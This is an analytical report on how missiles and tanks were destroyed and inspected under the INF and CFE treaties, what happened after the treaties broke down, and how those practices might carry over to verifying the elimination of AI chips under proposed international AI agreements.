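The United States eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. These totals match what each side had declared in mid-1988, so the declarations also give most of the breakdown by type. The number of SS-20s comes from Harahan's history of the inspections.

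| Country | Missile | Number | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | SS-20 | 654 | June 1991 |
| Soviet Union | SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 | June 1991 |
| Soviet Union | SSC-X-4 | 80 | June 1991 |
| Soviet Union | SS-12 | 718 | December 1989 |
| Soviet Union | SS-23 | 239 | December 1989 |
| United States | Pershing II and BGM-109G | 677 | June 1991 |
| United States | Pershing IA | 169 | December 1989 |

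This is an average of about 75 missiles a month over three years, but the treaty required a faster start because 1,126 shorter-range missiles had to be destroyed within 18 months. At a steady rate for each class, the two countries would have destroyed about 106 missiles a month until December 1989 and about 44 a month after that.

Soviet crews destroyed their SS-12 missiles well ahead of this schedule. They finished in July 1989, less than 14 months after the treaty took effect, so they must have averaged more than 50 a month at Saryozek.

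The limit of 200 warheads after 29 months prevented a rush at the end. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could keep at most 66 of these missiles for the last seven months. It destroyed the last two about three weeks before the deadline, and the United States finished at around the same time. The Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 launchers three days before the deadline.

### The three CFE deadlines

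The CFE Treaty required each state to complete a quarter of its reductions within 16 months, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months. The low first target presumably gave states time to open sites and train crews. The second target stopped them from leaving most of the work to the last year.

The members as a whole beat both interim targets. Lachowski, an analyst at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put the total at about 17,450 weapons by November 1993, roughly 35 per cent of the required reductions. But GAO found that the larger eastern countries had made all of their group's reductions, so some smaller ones had not started. Wallner's *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (1997) puts the members' total at more than 70 per cent, or about 35,000 weapons, by November 1994.

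The pace of reductions rose from about 1,090 weapons a month in the first phase to 1,460 in the second, then fell to 1,040 in the third, partly because NATO was running out of weapons to reduce. By the end of March 1995, NATO members had completed 90 per cent of their reductions, while the eastern states had completed 70 per cent of theirs and Belarus had stopped work.

### Which total to believe

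By the November 1995 deadline, the members had reduced 47,424 weapons. Wallner gives the starting date for this count as July 1994, evidently a slip for July 1992, when the treaty took effect. The table compares his figures with the fall in the members' declared holdings over the same 40 months, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Levels*.

| Category | Reductions under the treaty | Fall in holdings |
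|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 18,295 | 22,164 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 17,435 | 26,203 |
| Artillery | 9,349 | 12,495 |
| Combat aircraft | 2,096 | 3,494 |
| Attack helicopters | 249 | 488 |
| Total | 47,424 | about 64,850 |

The second column is larger because a state's holdings also fell when it exported weapons or took them home. The figures for individual states show how misleading this can be:

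| State | Reduction liability | Fall in holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | more than 10,000 | 17,336 |
| Germany | about 10,800 | 13,701 |
| United States | 2,382 | 8,128 |
| Ukraine | 5,222 | 4,391 |
| Belarus | 3,758 | 2,058 |
| Poland | 2,120 | 2,791 |

American holdings in Europe fell by 8,128 weapons, but the United States destroyed only 643. It gave thousands to allies and withdrew others when it cut its forces there. Romania is not in the table because its liability is harder to establish, but its holdings fell from 10,603 to 5,308.

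By May 1996 the members had announced more than 58,000 reductions, according to FAS. This figure includes both obligatory reductions, some of them late, and voluntary ones by Poland, Romania and others that no longer needed the weapons. The members had only about 2,500 obligatory reductions left to make at the deadline, so at least 8,000 of the increase from the earlier count of 47,424 must have been voluntary reductions or weapons which that count had left out. The earlier count is the better figure for reductions made under the treaty and on time. Lachowski rounds it to nearly 50,000 in *Conventional arms control and security cooperation in Europe*.

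Holdings kept falling long after that, for reasons mostly unrelated to the treaty. In January 2014 the United States had nine tanks in the treaty area, although the treaty allowed it 4,006, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2014).

### How Germany disposed of an inherited army

Germany had the largest liability after Russia because it took over the East German army in October 1990 but accepted the limits intended for West Germany alone. The East German stocks included 2,342 tanks, 6,639 armoured vehicles, 2,465 pieces of artillery and about 300,000 tons of ammunition, according to Nassauer's *An Army Surplus* (1995).

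The German army soon decided that it did not want 98 per cent of the tanks, but only a few small or experimental plants could dismantle weapons within the environmental rules, even though Germany had suspended many of those rules in the east. Soldiers had to guard the stocks until companies built more plants. Officials concluded that shipping a weapon to a country that would pay for the transport was cheaper and faster than storing it and paying to destroy it.

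Exports from East German stocks in 1992 and 1993 included 139 tanks, 247 armoured vehicles and 459 pieces of artillery. Germany also reclassified some weapons and set others aside as targets, including 104 T-72 tanks. It scrapped its oldest equipment first, T-54s and T-55s before T-72s. All 140 aircraft it destroyed were old MiG-21s, which a company in Dresden finished dismantling by the end of 1993.

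It is unclear how many tanks Germany had scrapped by then, because the government gave parliament two figures in early 1994, 956 and 1,432. Its two figures for armoured vehicles (2,074 and 2,087) and for artillery (814 and 842) are closer. Even by the lower figures, Germany had destroyed almost a third of the tanks it owed and more than a third of the other weapons. It finished at the end of May 1995, almost six months early.

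By the end of 1993 the German government had spent DM 903 million on disposing of East German equipment, DM 733 million of it on destruction and the rest on storage and guards. These sums seem to cover everything the army inherited, including 109,100 tons of ammunition destroyed by then, so they are much higher than the cost of disposing of the treaty weapons alone.

The German government expected to earn about DM 1.5 billion from sales by 1997, roughly what it expected the dismantling to cost. The sales forecast was probably optimistic. Government documents give two different totals for sales up to 1993, DM 595 million and DM 338 million.

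Environmental rules also raised the cost, though nobody seems to have published how much they added. Germany sent torpedoes to Sweden for destruction because destroying them at home would have cost too much. Some trucks that carried humanitarian aid abroad stayed there with their cargo because scrapping them under German law would have been expensive.

### What it cost to destroy a weapon

States reported their costs in different ways, so the averages below are rough. The sums for Belarus, Russia and all members, and the higher figure for Germany, come from Renner's *Cost of Disarmament* (1996). The lower German figure comes from Wallner.

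| State | Reported or estimated cost | Weapons | Average per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | $33 million | 3,758 | $8,800 |
| Russia, remaining weapons east of the Urals | $21 million | about 10,000 | $2,100 |
| Germany, higher figure | DM 864 million, or just over $500 million | at most 10,800 | at least $47,000 |
| Germany, lower figure | more than DM 100 million, or about $60 million | at most 10,800 | at least $5,400 |
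| All members | $1–2 billion | 47,424 | $21,000–42,000 |

The higher German figure is more than eight times the lower one. Renner describes the higher figure as spending on CFE destruction, but it is so close to what Germany had spent on destroying all East German material that it probably includes ammunition and other equipment. The lower figure is more plausible as the cost of cutting up tanks, since it is in the same range as the estimate from Belarus. If so, the total for all members may also be too high. But such estimates usually leave out the wages of the soldiers who did the work.

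Published costs by method are even scarcer. FAS calls Poland's wrecking ball cheap but gives no prices for any method. Costs by type of weapon are slightly better documented. In August 1992 a Ukrainian deputy defence minister said that destroying a T-54 tank cost over 7,000 roubles and an armoured personnel carrier over 4,000, presumably because the tank's gun and turret needed extra cuts. Inflation was so fast that converting these sums to dollars would mean little.

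Scrap sales could cover the whole cost of destruction. The Czech Republic had spent $2 million by early 1994 and apparently recovered all of it. Spain spent 610 million pesetas between 1992 and 1994 and earned about 2 billion from reused materials.

For the United States, inspection and administration cost far more than destruction. GAO expected the United States to spend more than $134 million on the CFE Treaty in the first three years. Destroying 643 old weapons would have cost about $30 million, even at the higher German average. The INF Treaty was more expensive to inspect. The American inspection agency's planned budget of $120 million a year equals about $134,000 per missile over three years, though it also covered visits to bases and permanent monitoring at Votkinsk.

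The largest cost was sometimes the money an owner could have made by selling the weapon. In its last weeks, the East German government agreed to sell T-55s to an American company for $10,000 each and T-72s for $200,000 each. Nassauer thinks these sales probably never went through, but the prices give some idea of the market. At those prices, an owner who scrapped a T-55 gave up about as much as it would have cost Belarus to destroy the tank, and an owner who scrapped a T-72 gave up more than twenty times that cost. This helps explain why, as The Independent reported, every member tried to destroy its oldest equipment and keep the newest.

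### Why Belarus stopped

Belarus, a country of ten million people, inherited 3,457 Soviet tanks and thousands of other weapons. It had to cut this arsenal by 3,758 weapons while its economy was collapsing. In 1993 it asked the United States to pay through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which Congress had set up to help former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. The United States did not respond because it did not want to set a precedent of paying for every successor state. Belarus then proposed a voluntary fund for all treaty members, but only Russia and Ukraine actively supported it.

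In March 1994 Belarusian officials warned that they might declare *force majeure*, meaning that circumstances beyond their control prevented them from complying. Later that month William Perry, the American defence secretary, promised $5 million each to Belarus and Ukraine. This was less than a sixth of what Belarus had said it needed, but according to FAS it was enough to keep the work going through 1994.

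On 23 February 1995 President Lukashenka of Belarus suspended all CFE reductions, calling the cost "economically unjust". A deputy foreign minister soon said Belarus would resume if it received funding immediately. NATO countries protested without effect. Belarus also said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them, so its complaint was partly about lost sales.

Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, visited Minsk in late August. In September Belarus announced that it would start again but miss the deadline. Wallner writes that the work resumed in October, after Kinkel had promised support and the first technical assistance had arrived.

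When the deadline passed, Belarus still had 548 tanks, 446 armoured vehicles and 88 aircraft to reduce. On 17 November all 30 members, including Belarus, issued a statement naming the states that had not complied. Ten days later Belarus submitted a plan to finish by 26 April 1996, but it missed that date too.

Belarus was poor, but it had a strong bargaining position. At its average cost per weapon, destroying the last 1,082 weapons would have cost about $9.5 million, a small sum for the Western governments that wanted the treaty to succeed. Lukashenka gave them a reason to pay by stopping the destruction nine months before the deadline. The American fear of setting a precedent was therefore reasonable, but the refusal to pay in 1993 may have prolonged the delay.

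### Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan

Russia and Ukraine were late mainly because of a political dispute over how to divide the Black Sea Fleet. The fleet included marines and coastal defence units with tanks and artillery, so neither country would accept the reductions that went with those units. In November 1995 the Russian General Staff announced that Russia had met its obligations by reducing far more than 10,000 weapons. Wallner accepts this only if the fleet's weapons are left out, because counting them would have put both countries above their limits.

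Russia also understated its surplus by listing several hundred weapons as due for removal from the treaty area, although the treaty did not exempt such weapons. Most of them were in the flank zone, where Russia wanted to keep more forces than the treaty allowed.

Kazakhstan had no treaty-limited weapons in the part of its territory that the treaty covered. Its delay was in meeting the separate Soviet pledge to scrap equipment east of the Urals, and Russia also missed that deadline.

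Armenia and Azerbaijan exceeded their limits for a different reason. They were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, and inspectors could not safely visit the area. At the deadline, Armenia was 65 armoured vehicles over its limit and Azerbaijan was 615 over. Azerbaijan had declared 1,142 more weapons in total than in July 1992.

### Did sites, labour or inspectors slow the work?

Political disputes and shortages of money explain most of the missed deadlines. A lack of sites mattered more at the beginning, as in Germany, but once a site was running it could destroy many tanks. At Buccino, Italian contractors cut up 632 tanks in nine and a half months, about 66 a month. Belarus needed to average only 94 weapons a month across four sites, or about 23 at each.

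Labour does not seem to have been scarce either. If a crew took two to three days per tank, as StrategyPage reports, and worked 250 days a year, about 45 to 65 crews could have destroyed all 18,295 tanks within the 40-month deadline. The governments that fell behind had large armies and many unemployed workers, though they still had to pay for fuel, equipment and wages.

INF inspectors could have delayed the work by arriving late, but each side had a strong interest in sending its teams promptly because it wanted the other's missiles destroyed.

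Under the CFE treaty, states could destroy their equipment without waiting for inspectors, although a British minister told Parliament that NATO aimed to witness every destruction event in the east (Hansard, 1994). Treaty members carried out 2,351 inspections of all kinds during the reduction period. NATO countries led 1,557 of them, while Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova led none.

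## What did the destruction achieve after the treaties broke down?

The limits, data exchanges and inspections under the two treaties did not last, but the missiles and tanks already destroyed stayed destroyed. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it relied partly on old Soviet tanks from storage, so the war gives some idea of how useful the destroyed tanks might have been.

### How the CFE Treaty ended

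The CFE Treaty balanced two alliances, one of which dissolved before the treaty entered into force. In 1999 the members signed a revised version. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia won the right to keep far more equipment in the Caucasus and in return agreed to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova. Russia ratified the revision in 2004. NPR (2007) reported that the United States and other NATO members refused to ratify it until the Russian forces had left. The revision never took effect.

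Russia suspended its participation in the original CFE treaty on 12 December 2007. It argued that it had done what was needed to withdraw its forces and that NATO had no good reason to delay ratification. It also objected that the Baltic states had joined NATO without accepting any limits, and that enlargement could take NATO over its ceilings. The center calls the claim about ceilings false because they applied to the original western group, which the new members never joined. That is legally correct, but Poland and Hungary were now NATO allies whose weapons still counted in the same group as Russia's, so the ceilings no longer balanced the two sides they were written for.

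The CFE treaty let a member withdraw but had no provision for suspension, as noted by the Arms Control Association and by State Department spokesman Sean McCormack in his *Statement Regarding Russian "Suspension" of the CFE Treaty* (2007). Russia skipped a data exchange in 2007, while the 22 NATO members in the treaty went ahead with theirs.

Russia also refused all inspections from then on, according to Kimball. Four years later, in November 2011, the United States responded by refusing Russian inspections of its bases, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*, but it continued to carry out the treaty with every other member.

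Russia formally withdrew from the CFE treaty on 7 November 2023. Russia called the treaty "hopelessly outdated" in a statement published by the OSCE, the European security organisation, and said that NATO had grown past the treaty's levels. The Moscow Times (2023) reported that the Russian foreign ministry also called NATO directly responsible for fomenting the war in Ukraine and objected to Finland's membership and Sweden's application.

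NATO's members announced the same day that they would suspend the treaty. NATO condemned the withdrawal and the war, and said its members could not keep to a treaty that Russia ignored. Sullivan (2023), *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, gives the American legal argument that circumstances essential to the members' consent had fundamentally changed. Belgium used the same argument in its notice to the other members. The American suspension took effect on 7 December. According to RFE/RL, the State Department did not expect Russia's exit to change its forces in practice.

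Ukraine kept the treaty in force for almost three more years, even though it was under attack. Вишневський calls this absurd in the Ukrainian commentary *Не минуло й трьох років* (2026) and describes Ukraine as the last country in Europe where the treaty still applied. On 25 September 2026 President Zelensky suspended a 1996 document on the flank zone. It had limited Ukraine to 400 tanks, 400 armoured vehicles and 350 pieces of artillery in the Odesa region, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* (2026). Three days later he sent parliament a bill to suspend the treaty itself. On 3 October the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said he was waiting for the vote.

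### The 9M729 dispute

Russian officials had doubts about the INF Treaty long before it ended. By March 2005 the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, had raised the possibility of withdrawal with his American counterpart, according to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*. American intelligence agencies believe that Russia secretly began developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, around that time.

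The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American explanation of how Russia hid the missile. The treaty let a country test a cruise missile over long distances from a fixed launcher on land if it planned to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

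The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in July 2014. Russia apparently began to deploy the missile in December 2016. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and again in December 2017 without settling anything.

Russia at first denied that any such missile existed. After the United States published the name 9M729 in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the missile but said it was an upgraded version of a permitted one. It also said that the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test in September 2017.

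Inspectors could not resolve the dispute, because their right to visit had expired in 2001. Even with that right, they would have struggled to judge the missile's range by looking at it. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and its supporting infrastructure. Russia displayed the canister anyway to foreign military attachés and the press, but American and NATO officials stayed away. Russia said the 9M729 was slightly longer than a permitted missile only because it had a larger warhead and guidance system.

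The American case relied heavily on secret intelligence, so outsiders could not fully check it. But the United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. NATO governments, which had good reason to want the treaty to survive, accepted the case after classified briefings, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Russia's offer would not have answered the main charge, which was about the missile's range.

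The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019. Russia and the United States both suspended the treaty that day, and it ended on 2 August. NATO blamed Russia alone in its *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019).

### The missiles that came next

Russia has since used another intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine. Russia first struck Dnipro with it in November 2024, and later fired Oreshniks at western Ukraine and, in May 2026, at Bila Tserkva, near Kyiv. The missiles carried no nuclear warheads and did little damage. In September 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that a Russian brigade with Oreshniks was in Belarus, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*.

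The latest dispute over American systems concerns Norway. In September 2026, the Russian foreign ministry said that American systems there could launch missiles of the ranges the INF treaty had banned, and that Russia was planning how to strike such sites in a war. The source, *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026), was published by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, so it is better evidence of Russia's position than of what the United States has in Norway.

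Germany also plans conventional missiles with a range of up to 2,000 kilometres and expects the first systems to enter service from 2027, according to Khaama Press's *Russia Warns German Long-Range Missile Sites Would Become Legitimate Military Targets*. Germany was never a party to the INF Treaty, but it gave up its Pershing IAs because of it.

None of these weapons is a restored SS-20 or Pershing II. Experts believe the Oreshnik is a modified version of the Rubezh, a later Russian missile. Russia needed about a decade to develop and deploy the 9M729, and Russia and the United States went about 25 years without openly fielding a land-based missile of this class. The destruction therefore delayed a return to these weapons but could not prevent it, because both countries still knew how to build missiles.

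### What lapsed, and when

The treaties' other obligations ended at different times.

| Obligation | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| INF inspections | Expired in 2001 | Expired in 2001 |
| INF ban on missiles | Ended in August 2019, after the alleged violation | Ended in August 2019 |
| CFE data exchange | Stopped in December 2007 | Continued with members other than Russia until 2023 |
| CFE inspections at home | Refused from December 2007 | Refused to Russia from November 2011 |
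| CFE ceilings | Suspended in 2007, ended in November 2023 | Suspended in December 2023 |

The data exchange and inspections were the first parts of the CFE Treaty to fail, and members had used them to check whether the ceilings still held. By the time Russia left in 2023, other governments had gone almost 16 years without its declarations or any right to inspect its bases. They still had satellites, and private analysts have used commercial satellite images to count Russia's stored tanks during the war in Ukraine.

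### Russia's tanks come out of storage

The most detailed recent count comes from an analyst who uses the name Jompy. Euromaidan Press' *Russia has drained 72% of its Cold War tank reserve* (2026) gives the overall results, and UNITED24 Media's *Russia may have fewer than 900 combat ready tanks left in storage* explains how Jompy reached the lowest figure.

| Estimate | Tanks |
|---|---|
| In storage, February 2022 | 7,342 |
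| In storage, October 2025 | 2,478 |
| In storage, June 2026 | 2,088 |
| June 2026, without a site that seems to be a transit hub | about 1,598 |
| June 2026, also without tanks in poor condition | about 851 |

At one base, about 200 T-62s had not moved for at least two years while other equipment left. At another, Russia had passed over about 250 early T-72s. Jompy considered the condition of such vehicles because a tank that Russia has ignored during a long war is probably not worth repairing.

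The first three figures are fairly reliable, since other analysts can check the images. The figure of 851 depends much more on judgement, because satellite images can show a missing turret or heavy rust but not whether an engine works. Mechanics may have stripped parts from some of the tanks that left storage, so the fall of 5,254 can't be taken as the number of tanks that Russia returned to service.

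Russia has been taking fewer tanks out of storage lately. Its stocks fell by about 110 tanks a month between February 2022 and October 2025, and by about 50 a month over the next eight months. It seems to have taken the best ones first. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, had judged this to be the case earlier in the war, according to Ukrinform's *Russia removed up to 40% of tank reserves from storage facilities*. One base that held more than 600 T-80s before the war has about 80 left, according to UNITED24 Media. Jompy expects the T-80s fit for upgrading to last until about mid-2027, according to Defence Blog's *Satellite imagery suggests Russia’s tank reserve is nearly gone* (2026).

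Predictions that Russia will run out of tanks have been wrong before. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Running on empty* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence thought Russia was on track to exhaust its reserves of tanks and armoured vehicles by the end of that year. Six months after that date, Jompy still counted hundreds of usable tanks.

Another analyst, Delwin, reaches a much less hopeful conclusion for Ukraine. Delwin counts all armoured vehicles, including those in service, and finds that Russia has more now than in 2022, even after losing about 16,000. If losses stay at their 2025 level and production stays stable, the total will remain above the 2022 level until at least 2030, according to Trench Art's *Russia Has More Armored Vehicles Now Than In 2022*.

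The two estimates are compatible. Delwin draws on Jompy's work and also finds that Russia has slightly fewer tanks than in 2022. A country can empty its depots and still have a large army if it repairs the old vehicles and builds new ones. But Delwin's forecast assumes that losses won't rise. Russian commanders have increasingly attacked with infantry to protect their tanks from drones, and a return to large armoured attacks would use up vehicles faster.

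Russia still needs old tanks despite new production. Ukrainian intelligence said that Russia was preparing T-62s from the 1960s at a repair plant in the Zabaykalsky region because it was short of modern T-90Ms and T-72B3Ms. Ukrainian intelligence blamed the shortage on limited industrial capacity and a lack of imported parts. Most of the T-62s had stood outdoors for decades without maintenance and were in "unsatisfactory" condition. Calling the T-72B3M "new" can mislead, because it is an upgraded Soviet tank. When Russia runs out of old hulls, it will have to build complete tanks to replace its losses.

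### Would the destroyed tanks have been useful?

The war in Ukraine suggests that destruction removed weapons Russia could have used later. Russia has sent tanks to the front that were about as old as many of those it cut up in the 1990s. It reduced more than 10,000 weapons of all kinds under the CFE Treaty, and it would probably have used many of them if it had kept them.

The extra tanks Russia would have had without the destruction might not have mattered much at first. Russia started the war with 7,342 tanks in storage, and its repair plants needed years to work through them. A larger reserve would have let Russia keep replacing its losses for longer, but it would not have sped up repairs. Any benefit to Ukraine from the destruction would therefore be appearing only now, as the good stored tanks run out.

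Many of the destroyed tanks would also have decayed if they had been kept. In June 2026 Jompy judged that a little over half the tanks outside the transit hub were worth restoring. The share was probably higher in 2022, before Russia took better tanks from the reserve. But states mostly destroyed their oldest models, so the destroyed tanks would have been worse than average.

The opposing view is that states would have scrapped these weapons anyway, which is largely true of NATO countries. No ally wanted the American M-47s, and the German army rejected almost all the tanks it inherited from East Germany. Several countries later voluntarily cut far below their limits. Much the same may be true of the INF missiles. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has nearly finished replacing most of its nuclear-capable systems with newer versions.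 Few SS-20s would probably still be in service today, even without the treaty.

It is much less true of Russian tanks, and the different rules on either side of the Urals come close to an experiment. The treaty required Russia to destroy its surplus tanks under inspection west of the mountains, but to the east Russia had made only a political pledge to scrap part of its stocks, with no inspectors. Tanks from the 1960s were still in the Zabaykalsky region, far east of the Urals, in 2025. Nobody has shown that these tanks came from Europe before 1990, but they show that Russia did not reliably scrap old tanks when it was free to keep them.

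This also shows the limits of the CFE Treaty. It removed thousands of tanks from Europe but let Russia keep a large reserve out of the inspectors' reach, which Russia could bring back by rail. The treaty aimed to prevent a surprise attack. The reserve takes months to repair, so it is not much use for that, but it has been very useful in a war that has lasted more than four years.

### Did compliance leave some states weaker?

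NATO members kept to the CFE ceilings for 16 years after Russia stopped applying the treaty. This did little to weaken their forces, because they held far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed. By 2014, for example, the United States had only nine tanks left in the treaty area. Some European governments had few tanks to spare for Ukraine in 2022, but the treaty had not prevented them from buying more.

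Compliance had other drawbacks. The United States gave Russia data for several years without receiving any. It also said in 2023 that suspending the CFE treaty would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises, so the rules had caused NATO some inconvenience.

The INF Treaty restricted the United States more directly. Russia was testing and deploying the 9M729 while the United States had no land-based missile of that class and could not flight-test one. But the treaty had always allowed such missiles on ships and aircraft. James Mattis, the American defence secretary, said in 2017 that the violation would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", which is a fair estimate of the damage up to then. He later called the situation "untenable", which explains why the United States would not accept it for good.

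Ukraine has the strongest case for saying that disarmament weakened it. It had to reduce 5,222 weapons in the 1990s, and some of them would have been useful in 2022. All of its territory was inside the treaty area, so unlike Russia, it could not store surplus weapons where the limits didn't apply. Its tank limit was almost two-thirds of Russia's, but Russia's limit applied only west of the Urals.

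Even so, Sybiha, a member of Ukraine's government, said the treaty had not restricted Ukraine's resistance or the strengthening of its defences during the war, according to Ukrinform's *ウクライナは防衛能力の制限を受け入れない* (2026). Вишневський describes the same treaty as a voluntary limit on Ukraine's sovereignty. Sybiha is more convincing on the practical effect, since other members were sending Ukraine weapons and were unlikely to object if it exceeded a ceiling. Ukraine did lose weapons earlier, when it destroyed its surplus, but it was so short of money that it is doubtful it would have kept them in working order for thirty years.

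### Could CFE rules be part of a settlement in Ukraine?

Loïc Simonet worked on the CFE Treaty as an adviser to France's mission to the OSCE. In *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (2025), he writes that the treaty's definitions, weapon categories and procedures could one day inspire a comprehensive ceasefire in Ukraine, with monitoring and verification. He credits the treaty with more than 72,000 weapons eliminated and more than 5,500 inspections over 20 years.

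The procedures would save negotiators a lot of work, because they would not have to define a tank or argue about where to cut one. But the old treaty's five categories do not cover small drones, which have become so dangerous that Russia holds its tanks back. A limit that stopped at the Urals would also again leave out Russian depots to the east.

Sybiha said in October 2026 that Ukraine would accept no limit on the size or use of its forces, and no "demilitarisation" under any name. Russia would presumably resist equal ceilings, and limits on Ukraine alone would not resemble the CFE Treaty at all. Ukraine might accept inspections and data exchange more easily, because they would not have to reduce its forces.

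Other Europeans have been more open to reviving old agreements. UNN's *Europe is ready to discuss with Russia the revival of Cold War-era* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that European officials at talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 were willing to discuss limits on missile deployments and the return of arrangements such as the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory. They insisted that a settlement in Ukraine must come first. In *After Abu Dhabi*, the European Council on Foreign Relations recommends that Europe offer its own plan, with inspections, disarmament talks and observers at exercises, though it thinks Moscow will probably refuse. In 2023 the Russian foreign ministry had ruled out any arms control agreement with NATO members for the time being (TASS, 2023).

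Missile limits may have a slightly better chance, because both sides have shown interest in them. In December 2021 Russia proposed a ban on deploying intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles where they could reach the other side's territory. That ban would now also affect Russia's own missiles, including any Oreshniks in Belarus.

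## Which destruction and inspection methods could be used on AI chips?

The closest thing to an elimination protocol for AI chips is one paragraph in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate its inspections.

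Under Article V(7) of the draft, a broken or surplus chip still counts as a working one until the Technical Body has arranged certification of its destruction. States could destroy chips only under oversight and by an approved method, and they would need express permission to salvage or resell components. Scher and colleagues leave the methods to an annex they have not yet written.

The rule on broken chips is stricter than the CFE Treaty, which let a state leave some weapons awaiting disposal out of its count and claim credit for crashed aircraft on documentary evidence. The rule would stop a state from writing off a thousand chips as faulty and then secretly repairing them. But a state that lost chips in a fire would have to produce the remains, because Article V(7) makes no allowance for missing chips. The CFE Treaty's 1.5 per cent allowance for accidents would be too generous for chips,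 since it would cover 15,000 in every million.

The draft relies mainly on gathering chips in declared data centres and monitoring them there. Scher and colleagues think this is currently the only feasible option short of destroying all existing stockpiles, because today's chips have such limited security features. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's web version of the same article, adds that gathering the chips would make them easier to destroy if a state kept breaking the rules.

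Even an agreement that let data centres keep running might mean scrapping a lot of hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may have to replace insecure chips to monitor AI through the chips' built-in security features.

### Later proposals, and what governments have agreed

Later proposals have added little about destruction. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals into tables. Four of the proposals include kill switches for chips, but the tables have no category for destroying chips. The paper says only that hidden computing capacity, once found, is "brought under monitoring or dismantled". Its categories are broad, though, and one of the eight proposals, the MIRI draft, does cover destruction.

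The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario written as a recommendation to governments. According to a critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the scenario would let the United States and China each destroy the other's computing hardware if it was willing to lose its own. This would be a deterrent, and inspectors would not verify the destruction as they did under the INF and CFE treaties.

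No government appears to have adopted any of these plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a conference version of the draft published in July 2026, still said that the political will for the agreement did not exist. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but President Trump said that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance.

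In November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, which could in principle include rules for scrapping chips.

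### How the treaty practices compare

Some of the INF and CFE methods would work better on AI chips than others, mainly because a chip is easy to ruin but hard to identify. No one has yet tested these methods on chips under a treaty, so the assessments below are judgements.

| Treaty practice | Verdict for chips | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete presentation | Needs changing | Owners present the whole package with its memory, and inspectors test a sample |
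| Damage to named parts | Transfers | The parts are the processor and each memory stack |
| Cuts away from assembly joints | Fails | A limit on fragment size replaces the measured cut |
| Control of salvage | Needs changing | Owners may keep only the parts on an agreed list |
| Serial numbers | Needs changing | Inspectors read them beforehand, because shredding destroys them |
| Continuous observation | Transfers | The watch lasts from the test until the last fragment |
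| Joint certificate | Transfers | One certificate covers a whole batch |

### What counts as a complete chip?

A tank had to arrive at a CFE reduction site with its hull, turret and gun joined together. An AI chip is also made of joined parts, typically one or more processors and several stacks of fast memory that the manufacturer bonds to a common base. The result, called a package, fits in one hand. It sits on a circuit board, and a common type of server holds eight packages.

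Factories make an AI chip's processor and memory separately. Scher and colleagues list memory production, processor production, testing, packaging and assembly as separate steps for inspectors to monitor. Their draft defines AI chips as integrated circuits, and they note that an annex would need a more precise definition, so it is unclear whether a package without its memory would count as an AI chip.

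The best unit to count is probably the package with all its memory. A processor without fast memory is of little use for large AI models, and if inspectors counted servers, an owner could present some with empty sockets. If a package arrived with a memory stack missing, the owner could have to account for the stack, as Hungary did for its missing breech blocks.

Inspectors would also need an agreed drawing of each model, because they could not rely on counting the parts they saw. Nvidia's full design for the H100, a widely used AI chip, has six memory stacks, but the standard version for large servers uses only five.

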